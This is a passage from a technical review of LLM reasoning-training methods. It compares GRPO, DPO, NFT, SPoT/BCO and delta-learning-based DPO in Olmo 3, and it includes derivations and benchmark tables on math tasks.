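Across all runs, groups of two reached 98.1% of the average accuracy of groups of 16 with an eighth as many solutions. That percentage somewhat overstates how well the small groups did because it includes the accuracy the models had before training. On the distilled model, which had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, groups of two achieved about 85% of the gain that groups of 16 did, in less than a fifth of the training time.

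In Meta's tests of group size, GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with groups of four, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Very small groups may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, though the gap between four and eight is only slightly larger than the reported error.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The formal link between DPO and GRPO is strongest for solutions sampled from the current model. With stored solutions, the margins move away from zero and DPO weights each pair differently. GRPO's advantages stay the same however far the model has moved, and only clipping limits further movement. The contrast between correct and wrong solutions is also guaranteed to point towards higher accuracy only when the current model writes them. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

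Wu and colleagues' general definition of a contrastive loss is also very broad, covering any loss whose gradient raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, with arbitrary weights on each. NCA and KTO fit this definition but behaved quite differently from DPO on the Eurus data, so knowing that losses are contrastive is little help in predicting accuracy when their weights differ.

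Like GRPO, DPO automatically leaves out problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, which accounts for part of GRPO's advantage over older methods. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with Reinforce, a simpler policy-gradient method that raises the probability of every correct solution and lowers that of every wrong one. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Reinforce averaged 53.9% and GRPO 56.3%. When they removed these problems from Reinforce's training, it reached 56.4%. Most of the harm had come from problems on which every attempt failed, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation made little difference.

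### GRPO with old samples

Lanchantin and colleagues did not test semi-online GRPO, because they saw no theoretical justification for applying its loss to old samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* has since derived a group-relative update without assuming that the samples come from the current model.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how well GRPO learns from old samples. Standard GRPO often makes about four updates before drawing new samples. They made 1,024, so a run of 4,096 updates needed only four rounds of sampling. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 blocked more and more tokens as the model changed, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first but collapsed partway through training.

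The collapse happened because GRPO repeatedly lowered the probability of the same wrong solutions. Tian and colleagues searched wrong solutions for tokens whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its original value. Leaving only those tokens out of the loss did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the text after them did. By that point, the current model would almost never write the opening of such a solution, yet GRPO was still making large changes to the probability of the text that followed.

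To fix this, they drop a wrong solution from the loss if it contains any such token. With this rule and the wide clipping range, GRPO on old samples matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two thirds as long on average. On DeepSeek-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reached standard GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times as fast.

The finding resembles the damage from DPO on old pairs, where the loss keeps lowering the probability of solutions that the model has already stopped writing. DPO has some protection because its weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO needs an explicit rule. Either method can work with infrequent sampling if it limits how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected solutions.

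### The June 2026 comparison

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, June 2026) compared offline and online training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model that was already good at mathematics. For the offline methods, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and a checker marked them. Online GRPO used the trained model's own solutions. The researchers trained only small matrices added to the model's attention layers, a low-compute method called LoRA.

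| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2026 | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 16.7 | 5 of 30 |
| SFT | 87.6 | 6.7 | 2 of 30 |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3 | 6.7 | 2 of 30 |
| DPO | 94.2 | 13.3 | 4 of 30 |
| Online GRPO | 93.7 | 20.0 | 6 of 30 |

SFT on the stronger model's solutions lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 6 points, far more than chance would explain, while DPO and online GRPO left it unchanged. The AIME scores differ by too few problems to rank DPO, online GRPO and the starting model. Elsewhere in the same paper, DPO scores 93.5% on GSM8K and 30.0% on AIME 2026, which would mean nine AIME problems solved instead of four. DPO therefore preserved the model's accuracy, but there is no firm evidence that DPO improved it.

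Even DPO's advantage over SFT may have little to do with its loss function. DPO trained on about 1,800 pairs, while the other offline methods trained on about 75,000 solutions, and its learning rate was a tenth of theirs because higher rates made training diverge. As a result, DPO changed the model's parameters only one-thirteenth as much as SFT did, which gave the model less opportunity to lose abilities it already had.

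The two versions of GRPO show more clearly how much the source of the samples matters. Nikolich and colleagues compared the directions in which training moved the parameters by measuring the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine with SFT was about 0.74 for offline GRPO but 0.03 for online GRPO. A group-relative loss and plain imitation thus moved the parameters in fairly similar directions when they used the same stored solutions, and sampling from the model itself changed the direction much more. The learning rates differed here too, and the researchers found that a tenfold change in learning rate can by itself reduce the cosine to about 0.55. That effect is large, but it doesn't account for a cosine near zero.

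### Long solutions

Meta's limit of 2,048 tokens is short for models that reason at length, and online training takes more computation when solutions are long. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) argues for iterative Step-DPO over GRPO for such models. It argues that a single reward at the end of a long solution gives little indication of where an error occurred, and that generating complete solutions takes so much memory and computation that the researchers could not easily apply GRPO to larger models.

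The experiments on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that GRPO can work with less compute spent on sampling. Wu and colleagues reduced the number of solutions per problem, and Tian and colleagues reduced the number of refreshes. Neither group ran online DPO on the same models, so their experiments don't show whether Meta's tie between online DPO and GRPO extends beyond a model that writes fairly short solutions.

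## Negative-aware fine-tuning and Surgical Post-Training: scoring each solution separately

GRPO and DPO contrast correct solutions with wrong ones, while NCA scores each solution separately. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to online training in negative-aware fine-tuning (*NFT*), which they tested on mathematics. Huayu Chen had also led the work on NCA. In 2026, Surgical Post-Training (SPoT) scored solutions separately in offline training, using pairs in which a stronger model had corrected the weaker model's mistakes.

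### An implicit model of wrong answers

Suppose the current model $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ solves a problem with probability $p$. Its solutions are then a mixture of two distributions, $\pi^+$ over the correct ones and $\pi^-$ over the wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x) = p\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^-(y \mid x).$$

The goal is to turn the model into $\pi^+$, which would always be right. RAFT uses only the correct solutions for this, but the equation ties the two distributions together, so information about $\pi^-$ is also information about $\pi^+$. NFT therefore solves it for the wrong solutions and puts the model in training in the place of $\pi^+$:

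$$\pi_\theta^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x) - p\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-p}.$$

This is the implicit model of wrong answers. Its only adjustable part is $\pi_\theta$, so fitting it to wrong solutions by maximum likelihood, as in SFT, also trains $\pi_\theta$. With $R = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)$, the loss for one solution is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NFT}} = \begin{cases} -\log R & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{1-pR}{1-p} & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

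Chen, Zheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and model capacity, training on the wrong solutions alone is enough to reach $\pi^+$. NCA has the same target when $\beta$ is 1 and each solution is labeled right or wrong.

NFT's loss pushes up the log-probability of a correct solution with a constant force of 1, exactly as SFT does. It pushes down the log-probability of a wrong solution with a force of $pR/(1-pR)$, which shrinks as that solution becomes less probable. For a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, this force is 0.33 at the start and 0.026 once the wrong solution is a tenth as probable as it was. Making a correct solution less probable never lowers the loss.

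In practice, the researchers apply the loss to each token's ratio, because the ratio for a whole solution varies too much with length. The proof covers whole solutions, so the token version is an approximation. If $p$ is 0.25 and a token in a wrong solution becomes four times as probable, then $1-pR$ is zero and the loss is infinite, so the researchers put a floor under the fraction $(1-pR)/(1-p)$. A floor near zero, which penalizes such tokens very heavily, gave worse models than the default of 1.

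### Where NFT and GRPO coincide

Right after sampling, every $R$ is 1. If a quarter of the solutions are correct, each correct one gets an upward push of 1 and each of the three times as many wrong ones a downward push of 0.33, so the pushes balance. For a group of $n$ solutions, the update is

$$pn\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-),$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are again the average gradients for correct and wrong solutions. GRPO and all-pairs DPO with a fresh reference model move in this direction too. Weighting each problem by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ makes NFT's update identical to GRPO's, and a weight of $1-p$ matches the version without division by the standard deviation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used the second weight in their main runs.

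Pairwise NCA also starts by raising the likelihood of correct solutions and lowering that of wrong ones with equal weight. On the first update after sampling, losses that score solutions separately therefore move the model in the same direction as losses that compare them. They diverge only as the model moves away from the one that generated the samples. GRPO then relies on clipping, while NFT keeps raising the likelihood of correct solutions and gradually stops lowering that of wrong ones.

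### NFT on Qwen models

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 problems with integer answers. In each round, they sampled 16 solutions to each of 512 problems and made 16 updates. The main baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect, lets probabilities rise further before clipping, and penalises overlong answers. The table shows the average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

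| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RAFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT and DAPO are practically tied on both models. NFT's lead over GRPO is weaker evidence about the loss, because NFT, like DAPO, filtered out uninformative problems and GRPO did not. On the 32B model, NFT trailed DAPO on AIME 2024 (37.8% to 44.1%) and led slightly on AMC, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

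Imitating correct solutions produced most of the improvement. RAFT achieved 83% of NFT's gain on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. Wrong solutions apparently added the rest. They also kept the samples varied, as entropy fell during RAFT but rose during NFT and DAPO. However, RAFT weighted all problems equally, while NFT gave more weight to hard ones. The researchers found that this weighting helps by itself, so it may explain some of the 3.4-point and 6.4-point gaps between the two methods.

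The experiment doesn't isolate separate scoring either. The row labeled iterative DPO actually reports InfoNCA, which compares all 16 solutions to a problem with one another. It was unstable, so the researchers added an SFT term. NFT beat it by 2.8 points, but the two runs also differed in the SFT term, in how they weighted problems and in whether they worked on tokens or whole solutions. DAPO, which scores solutions relative to their group, did as well as NFT.

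### Correctness as classification

A simpler way to score solutions separately is to treat the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that labels each solution right or wrong. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy (BCE):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

Unlike pairwise NCA, it does not also push the chosen solution down, so the chosen implicit reward can keep rising instead of settling at $\log 2$. The upward push, $\sigma(-\hat r_w)$, weakens as the reward rises.

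Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, showed how this loss relates to DPO. Multiplying out the two logistic functions gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)} + e^{-\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}\right).$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the DPO loss, and the other two are positive, so the BCE loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Lowering BCE far enough therefore lowers DPO too. To bring the two closer, Jung and colleagues subtract a shift $\delta$ from both rewards, and they prove that the extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$. They call the resulting method binary classifier optimization (BCO). In their chat experiments, plain BCE did worse than DPO on one of the two datasets, and adding the shift improved BCE on both.

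The shift also brings back some of the dependence on the margin that separate scoring was supposed to remove. When $\delta$ is halfway between the two implicit rewards, the loss for a pair becomes $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$, which depends only on the margin. In the earlier example, the implicit rewards fell to −1 for the chosen solution and −4 for the rejected one. Plain BCE is then 1.33, only slightly below its starting value of 1.39, and pushes the chosen solution up with a force of 0.73. The shifted loss falls to 0.40 and pushes the chosen solution up and the rejected one down with equal forces of 0.18. In practice, $\delta$ is a running average over many pairs, so a single chosen solution that falls behind the others still gets a stronger push. But if all the rewards fall together, the average falls too, and the chosen solutions get no extra push.

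### Minimal corrections by a stronger model

Lin and Han (2026) developed SPoT at the University of Hong Kong and describe it in *Surgical Post-Training*. It applies both versions of the classification loss to an unusual kind of pair, in which the rejected solution is the model's own failed attempt and the chosen solution is a corrected version of it. The model first attempts each problem once, and an answer checker picks out the failures. An "oracle", which can be a person or a stronger model, then corrects each failed solution while changing as little as possible. Its prompt includes instructions to keep the correct parts and copy the weaker model's style.

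One problem is to count the rectangles in a 4 × 4 grid of dots. The model wrote that there were four rows and four columns, but then chose two lines out of five in each direction and got 10 × 10 = 100. The corrected solution ends with 36, which is 6 × 6.

A filter removes corrections in which more than 60% of the text is new, measured by the longest sequence of tokens that the original and corrected solutions share in the same order. The model also assigns higher probability to the corrections that remain. Its average perplexity, which is lower for more probable text, was 1.60 on these and 1.95 on the ones removed.

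A model trained with SPoT can learn from problems it never solves, unlike one that samples its own pairs. But the method depends on the oracle, which makes it a form of distillation. Lin and Han used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the oracle and paid about \$278 for 4,000 corrections.

### The test with 4,000 corrections

Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off, making two passes over the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. The mathematics column below averages the same six benchmarks as in the NFT experiment. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, the Connect Four test involves finding winning moves in 500 positions, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions. Reward-SFT is a control that uses only the BCE loss term for the chosen solution, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)$.

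| Training | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on the corrections | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT on the corrections | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT with BCE | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT with BCO | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

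The BCO version, which Lin and Han treat as their main method, gained 5.3 points in mathematics. Their headline figure of 6.2 points is an average over all nine tests, and Connect Four accounts for almost half of that. DPO and Reward-SFT improved about as much on Connect Four without getting better at mathematics, so the Connect Four gain probably has little to do with mathematical ability.

SFT on the same corrections gained 3.7 points in mathematics, so imitation alone can achieve most of SPoT's gain. SPoT's clearer benefit is in other abilities, since SFT lowered the IFEval score by 3 points and SPoT raised it. Lin and Han attribute this to the implicit reward, which pushes the model less as it moves away from the reference. But they also trained the SFT models at five times SPoT's learning rate, which by itself makes a model more likely to lose old skills.

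The corrections mattered about as much as the loss function. BCO lowered the mathematics average to 44.1% when the chosen solutions were 2,000 of Gemini's own, but the average reached 49.0% when they were 2,000 corrections. Using a weaker oracle, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, still raised AIME 2024 from 22.0% to 25.6% but barely changed AMC 2023.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 1,500 pairs, SPoT raised the mathematics average from 18.6% to 20.7% and left IFEval almost unchanged. SFT on the corrections reached 19.9% and lowered IFEval by 5 points.

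GRPO was better at mathematics than SPoT but needed about 104 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for SPoT. On the two AIME papers and AMC 2023, GRPO averaged 47.5% and SPoT 42.3%. Applying GRPO to the SPoT model raised the average to 54.7%, so the model seems to have learned something from the corrections that it did not learn from sampling with GRPO alone.

### DPO on the same corrections

DPO left mathematics accuracy where it was, 4.6 points below BCE and 5.2 below BCO, which were trained on the same pairs. Much of the gap comes from AIME. Without AIME, the averages are 59.9% before training, 60.0% for DPO, 62.3% for SFT on the corrections, 62.5% for BCE and 64.3% for BCO. The AIME scores in this comparison are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each problem was answered five times, not the 16 times that Lin and Han state.

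The solutions in each pair are nearly identical, which Pal and colleagues considered the most dangerous case for DPO, yet DPO did no damage. The implicit rewards of the chosen solutions stopped growing late in training, while those of the rejected solutions dropped sharply. Lin and Han conclude that ranking two solutions is not enough when one is simply right and the other wrong.

Surgical Post-Training compares BCE with DPO on the same data and with the same $\beta$, which comes closer to isolating the effect of separate scoring than anything in the NFT experiments. Both losses start with a gradient of magnitude 0.5 on each implicit reward, but BCE's gradients shrink more slowly. When the chosen reward is 0.5 and the rejected one is −2.5, DPO pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected one down with a gradient of only 0.047 each, while BCE's gradients are 0.378 and 0.076. DPO may have failed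 to improve simply because its updates became too small too early.

The Reward-SFT result supports this reading. Reward-SFT imitated the same corrections as plain SFT but scored 45.3% in mathematics, while plain SFT scored 50.5%. Lin and Han attribute this result to training only on correct solutions, which also makes the nearly identical wrong ones more probable. But plain SFT had the same side effect and still improved. Reward-SFT's loss, like DPO's, quickly dropped to almost zero. Running DPO with a smaller $\beta$, which delays this drop, would help to separate the two explanations.

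Adding an SFT term to DPO also closed most of the gap between DPO and SPoT. In a smaller comparison on AIME and AMC, DPO with the SFT term averaged 36.7%, SPoT 37.4% and the starting model 35.9%. SPoT's scores in this comparison match those from its run on 2,000 pairs, which was not its best run. On IFEval, SPoT still led by 2.6 points.

The next table sets the losses beside pairwise NCA.

| Loss | Data needed | What keeps the chosen solution's probability up | Fresh samples required? |
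|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise NCA | One correct and one wrong solution per problem | An upward push that grows as the implicit reward falls | No |
| NFT | The model's own solutions, labelled right or wrong, and the share that are right | A constant upward push, as in SFT, and a fading push on wrong solutions | Yes, in its online form; the tests renewed them every 16 updates |
| SPoT with BCE | The model's wrong solutions and minimal corrections | An upward push that grows as the implicit reward falls | No, one round of sampling is enough |
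| SPoT with BCO | The same | The same push, measured from a moving average that can itself fall | No, one round of sampling is enough |

### Other losses from 2026

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another success for separate scoring, but its comparisons are weak. The method trains the model to imitate correct solutions and adds 0.2 times the probability of each wrong one to the loss. Using the probability instead of its logarithm keeps the loss bounded. Taken literally, this also makes the push away from a wrong solution proportional to its probability, which is close to zero for a whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.7% on seven benchmarks after RIFT on MATH problems, 45.8% after imitating only its correct solutions, and 40.7% after DPO. The imitation run used five times RIFT's learning rate. The DPO run paired each of the model's solutions with the dataset's reference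 solution and treated the reference as the rejected one whenever the model was right, so it often trained the model against correct solutions.

A loss can also work well without scoring each solution separately. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, return to the InfoNCE form of noise-contrastive estimation, which compares each correct solution with all the wrong ones to the same problem. They sample new solutions every 16 updates, measure implicit rewards relative to the model that generated those solutions, and add a KL penalty for moving away from that model. Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0% on the six benchmarks with ReNCE, 61.8% with DAPO, 60.3% with GRPO and 57.8% with semi-online DPO.

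ReNCE trained only on problems that the model got wrong at least half the time. This filtering helped considerably, so ReNCE's lead is not due to its loss alone. DPO ranked last because of its AIME results. On the other four tests, it averaged 69.4%, ahead of GRPO at 67.4% and just behind ReNCE at 70.3%.

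## Olmo 3 and Kimi k1.5: DPO in the training of long-reasoning models

Most of the experiments so far treated DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives, but developers can also run one after the other. *Olmo 3* (Olmo Team, Ettinger and colleagues, 2025) describes such a sequence. The team works mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models along with the data and code behind them. The Olmo 3 Think models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The team reported scores after every stage of training, so readers can see what DPO contributed.

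### Three stages of training

The first stage is SFT on about 2.3 million examples. More than 850,000 are mathematical, and most of these are long solutions generated by the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. The second stage is one pass of DPO over up to 200,000 pairs, of which only about 19,000 have mathematical prompts. The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a version of GRPO without a KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. An answer checker or a set of test cases supplies the reward, except on some chat prompts, where a language model grades the answers.

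Sampling uses most of the compute in the third stage. Solutions average more than 10,000 tokens and can reach 32,000. For the 7B model, generating them took about 14 times as much compute as training on them. The first full run took 15 days, though faster software later cut this to six days. The DPO stage needs no samples from Olmo because two other models generate the pairs beforehand.

Those two models are Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, both from Alibaba. For every prompt, the larger model's answer is the chosen one and the smaller model's is the rejected one. Nobody checks whether either is correct. This departs from the usual practice in mathematics, and the reasons come from a separate line of research.

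### Delta learning

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the quality of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference between its two answers. They hypothesized that training a model to prefer the chosen answers to worse ones can make it better than the chosen answers, even when those are no better than what it can already write and imitating them does not help or even does harm.

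An experiment on formatting demonstrates this most clearly. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it at 6.1. The unequal pairs trained the model to use more or fewer headings without setting a limit on the change.

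For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu 3 8B, an SFT model based on Llama 3.1. They paired answers from two small models of the same family, always labeling the larger model's answer as chosen. The table compares the accuracy of the model that wrote the chosen answers with Tülu's after DPO.

| Preference data | MATH, chosen writer | MATH, Tülu | GSM8K, chosen writer | GSM8K, Tülu |
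|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 41.6 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 39.6 | 40.9 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.1 | 42.6 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | 42.6 | – | 84.2 |

The original pairs came from much larger models, and the GPT-4o judging alone cost about \$10,000. The best cheap dataset nearly matched them in mathematics. The GSM8K result in the second row is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because Tülu gained 3.8 points by training on chosen answers from a model that scored almost 10 points below it. The MATH gains are larger but are weaker evidence. All three models that wrote the chosen answers were already better than Tülu on MATH, so Tülu may have learned from stronger models.

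Labelling by model size is crude, but the labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their best dataset with GPT-4o, the MATH score fell by 2 points to 40.6%.

Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Larger differences in quality produced better models, but the benefit levelled off at a difference of about 0.55. Tülu got worse when trained on either of the two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter ones. In both cases, training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. The researchers suspect that this is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

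### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a random vector with independent normal components, and its true label is 1 if $\langle u^*, x \rangle > 0$ and 0 otherwise, for a unit vector $u^*$. Two teachers label the inputs by the same rule, with unit vectors $u_w$ and $u_l$ in place of $u^*$, and the first teacher is more accurate. The student assigns label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$, and training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's.

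The gradient of the student's log-probability for a label $y$ is $(y - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. Subtracting one teacher's gradient from the other's cancels the student's own prediction and leaves $(y_w - y_l)\,x$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(u_w - u_l).$$

Its component in the direction of the truth is proportional to $\langle u_w, u^*\rangle - \langle u_l, u^*\rangle$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are. Teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 to the truth are right about 60% and 53% of the time. They can still improve a student with a cosine of 0.8, which is right about 80% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated to the student's.

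The proof covers most pairs of teachers because random errors in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to unrelated. Language models may fit this assumption less well, since they learn from overlapping text and can share misconceptions. The theorem also holds only for a limited amount of training, after which the teachers' errors build up in the student.

### Pairs without an answer checker

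On AIME 2025, the larger of the two Qwen3 models scores 71.0% and the smaller 15.2%. If their results on each problem were independent, 60% of pairs on such problems would have a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one. In another 25% both answers would be wrong, in 11% both would be correct, and in 4% the chosen answer would be wrong and the rejected one correct. Filtering the pairs with an answer checker would keep only the first group.

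The model may still learn something from the remaining pairs, such as from a better-organised argument or an error that comes later. The approach also works for prompts with no known answer, which helps because nine-tenths of the dataset is not mathematical. The team filtered the chosen answers for unwanted topics and mentions of other developers, but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that a bad answer might provide a useful contrast.

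### SFT and DPO on the same answers

The team tested what the rejected answers contribute, using a development version of the 7B model that had finished SFT. They continued SFT on the chosen answers alone, and separately ran DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and the last column averages ten tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average |
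|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 35.1 |
| Olmo 7B after SFT | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

Further training to imitate the chosen answers lowered all ten benchmark scores, while DPO on the same answers raised the AIME 2025 score by 7.5 points. At least for this model, the chosen answers therefore became useful when training contrasted them with the rejected ones.

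Olmo Team and colleagues conjecture that imitation failed because the Qwen3 answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. Yet Qwen3 32B beat the Olmo model on all ten tests, so its answers were hardly weak in Geng and colleagues' sense. A mismatch in style could also explain the failure. Lin and Han's model and the Qwen3 model that Nikolich and colleagues trained also got worse at mathematics after SFT on a stronger model's solutions. DPO did not cause such a decline in either of those experiments or in Olmo's.

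The ablation does not include DPO on pairs labelled by an answer checker, or on pairs of Olmo's own solutions. It shows that the contrast mattered, but not that contrasting solutions from two Qwen models works better than contrasting correct and incorrect solutions.

### DPO before RLVR

To test whether DPO still helps when RLVR follows, the team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B model from two starting points, one after SFT and one after DPO.

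| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| SFT, RLVR | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

On AIME 2025, DPO and RLVR each added about 5 points to the SFT model's score, and together they added 6.6, so most of their benefits overlap on this test. They overlap less on AIME 2024, where RLVR alone barely helped and slightly lowered the DPO model's score. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, DPO slightly lowered the score and RLVR more than made up for the loss.

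These scores come from single runs. The team repeated its tests and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for AIME 2024, with 32 answers per problem. If AIME 2025 is similar, the 1.8 points that DPO added before RLVR are slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference, though that error doesn't include variation between training runs. The 2.2-point lead in the ten-test average is somewhat stronger evidence that DPO was worth keeping.

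The scores during RLVR also differ by task. On OMEGA, a collection of mathematics problems in 55 categories, starting from the SFT model or the DPO model led to about the same accuracy. RLVR trained this skill directly, since its data included 15,000 OMEGA training problems. On AIME 2025, the SFT model came close to the DPO model but did not pass it. On the chat test AlpacaEval, the DPO model kept its lead throughout.

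### The final models

The next table shows the released models at each stage. The longer RLVR run produced Olmo 3.1 Think, which exists only at the larger size. The 7B scores are averages over three evaluations.

| Stage | 7B: MATH | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: OMEGA | 32B: MATH | 32B: AIME 2024 | 32B: AIME 2025 | 32B: OMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.4 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 37.8 | 95.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 43.1 |
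| DPO | 92.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 40.5 | 95.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 45.2 |
| RLVR | 95.1 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 96.1 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Longer RLVR | – | – | – | – | 96.2 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 53.4 |

DPO improved seven of the eight scores, but the 7B model's MATH score fell by 2 points. MATH scores varied by only about 0.25 points when the evaluation was repeated, so the drop is unlikely to be sampling noise. RLVR then reversed the drop. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored highest after DPO and lost 3 points during RLVR.

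The 32B model's AIME 2025 score rose 11.9 points in the stages after SFT. DPO contributed 4.5 points, the first 750 steps of RLVR 1.8, and a further 1,550 steps 5.6. Accuracy was still rising when the team ran out of compute. They did not run RLVR for that long without DPO, so DPO may have raised the final accuracy, or it may only have reduced the number of RLVR steps needed to reach it.

The way the team chose its models probably makes the DPO stage look somewhat better than it is. They tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and used their own set of tests to find the best candidates, so a lucky score on a small test like AIME could influence the choice. The number of preference pairs mattered because different skills peaked at different points. In experiments on the version of Olmo that does not reason at length, scores on AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles stopped improving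 at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising when those two began to fall.

The gains also depend on another developer's models. After DPO, the 32B model scored 70.7% on AIME 2025, almost the same as the 70.9% the team measured for Qwen3 32B, so it seems to have caught up with its teacher. Olmo scored well above Qwen3 on this test only after the longer RLVR run. The AIME results therefore do not test the delta learning hypothesis's strongest claim, that a model can surpass the answers it learns to prefer.

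### Whether DPO extends what the model can solve

The Olmo Team measured pass@k on both AIME exams for up to 32 attempts, and the DPO model scored higher than the SFT model throughout. If DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally, pass@1 could have risen, but pass@k for large $k$ should have stayed the same, as it did for Gemma in Xiong and colleagues' experiment with Python. The DPO model's samples were not more varied, since its next-token distribution had lower entropy, but they included a correct solution to more of the problems. The team concludes that DPO expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

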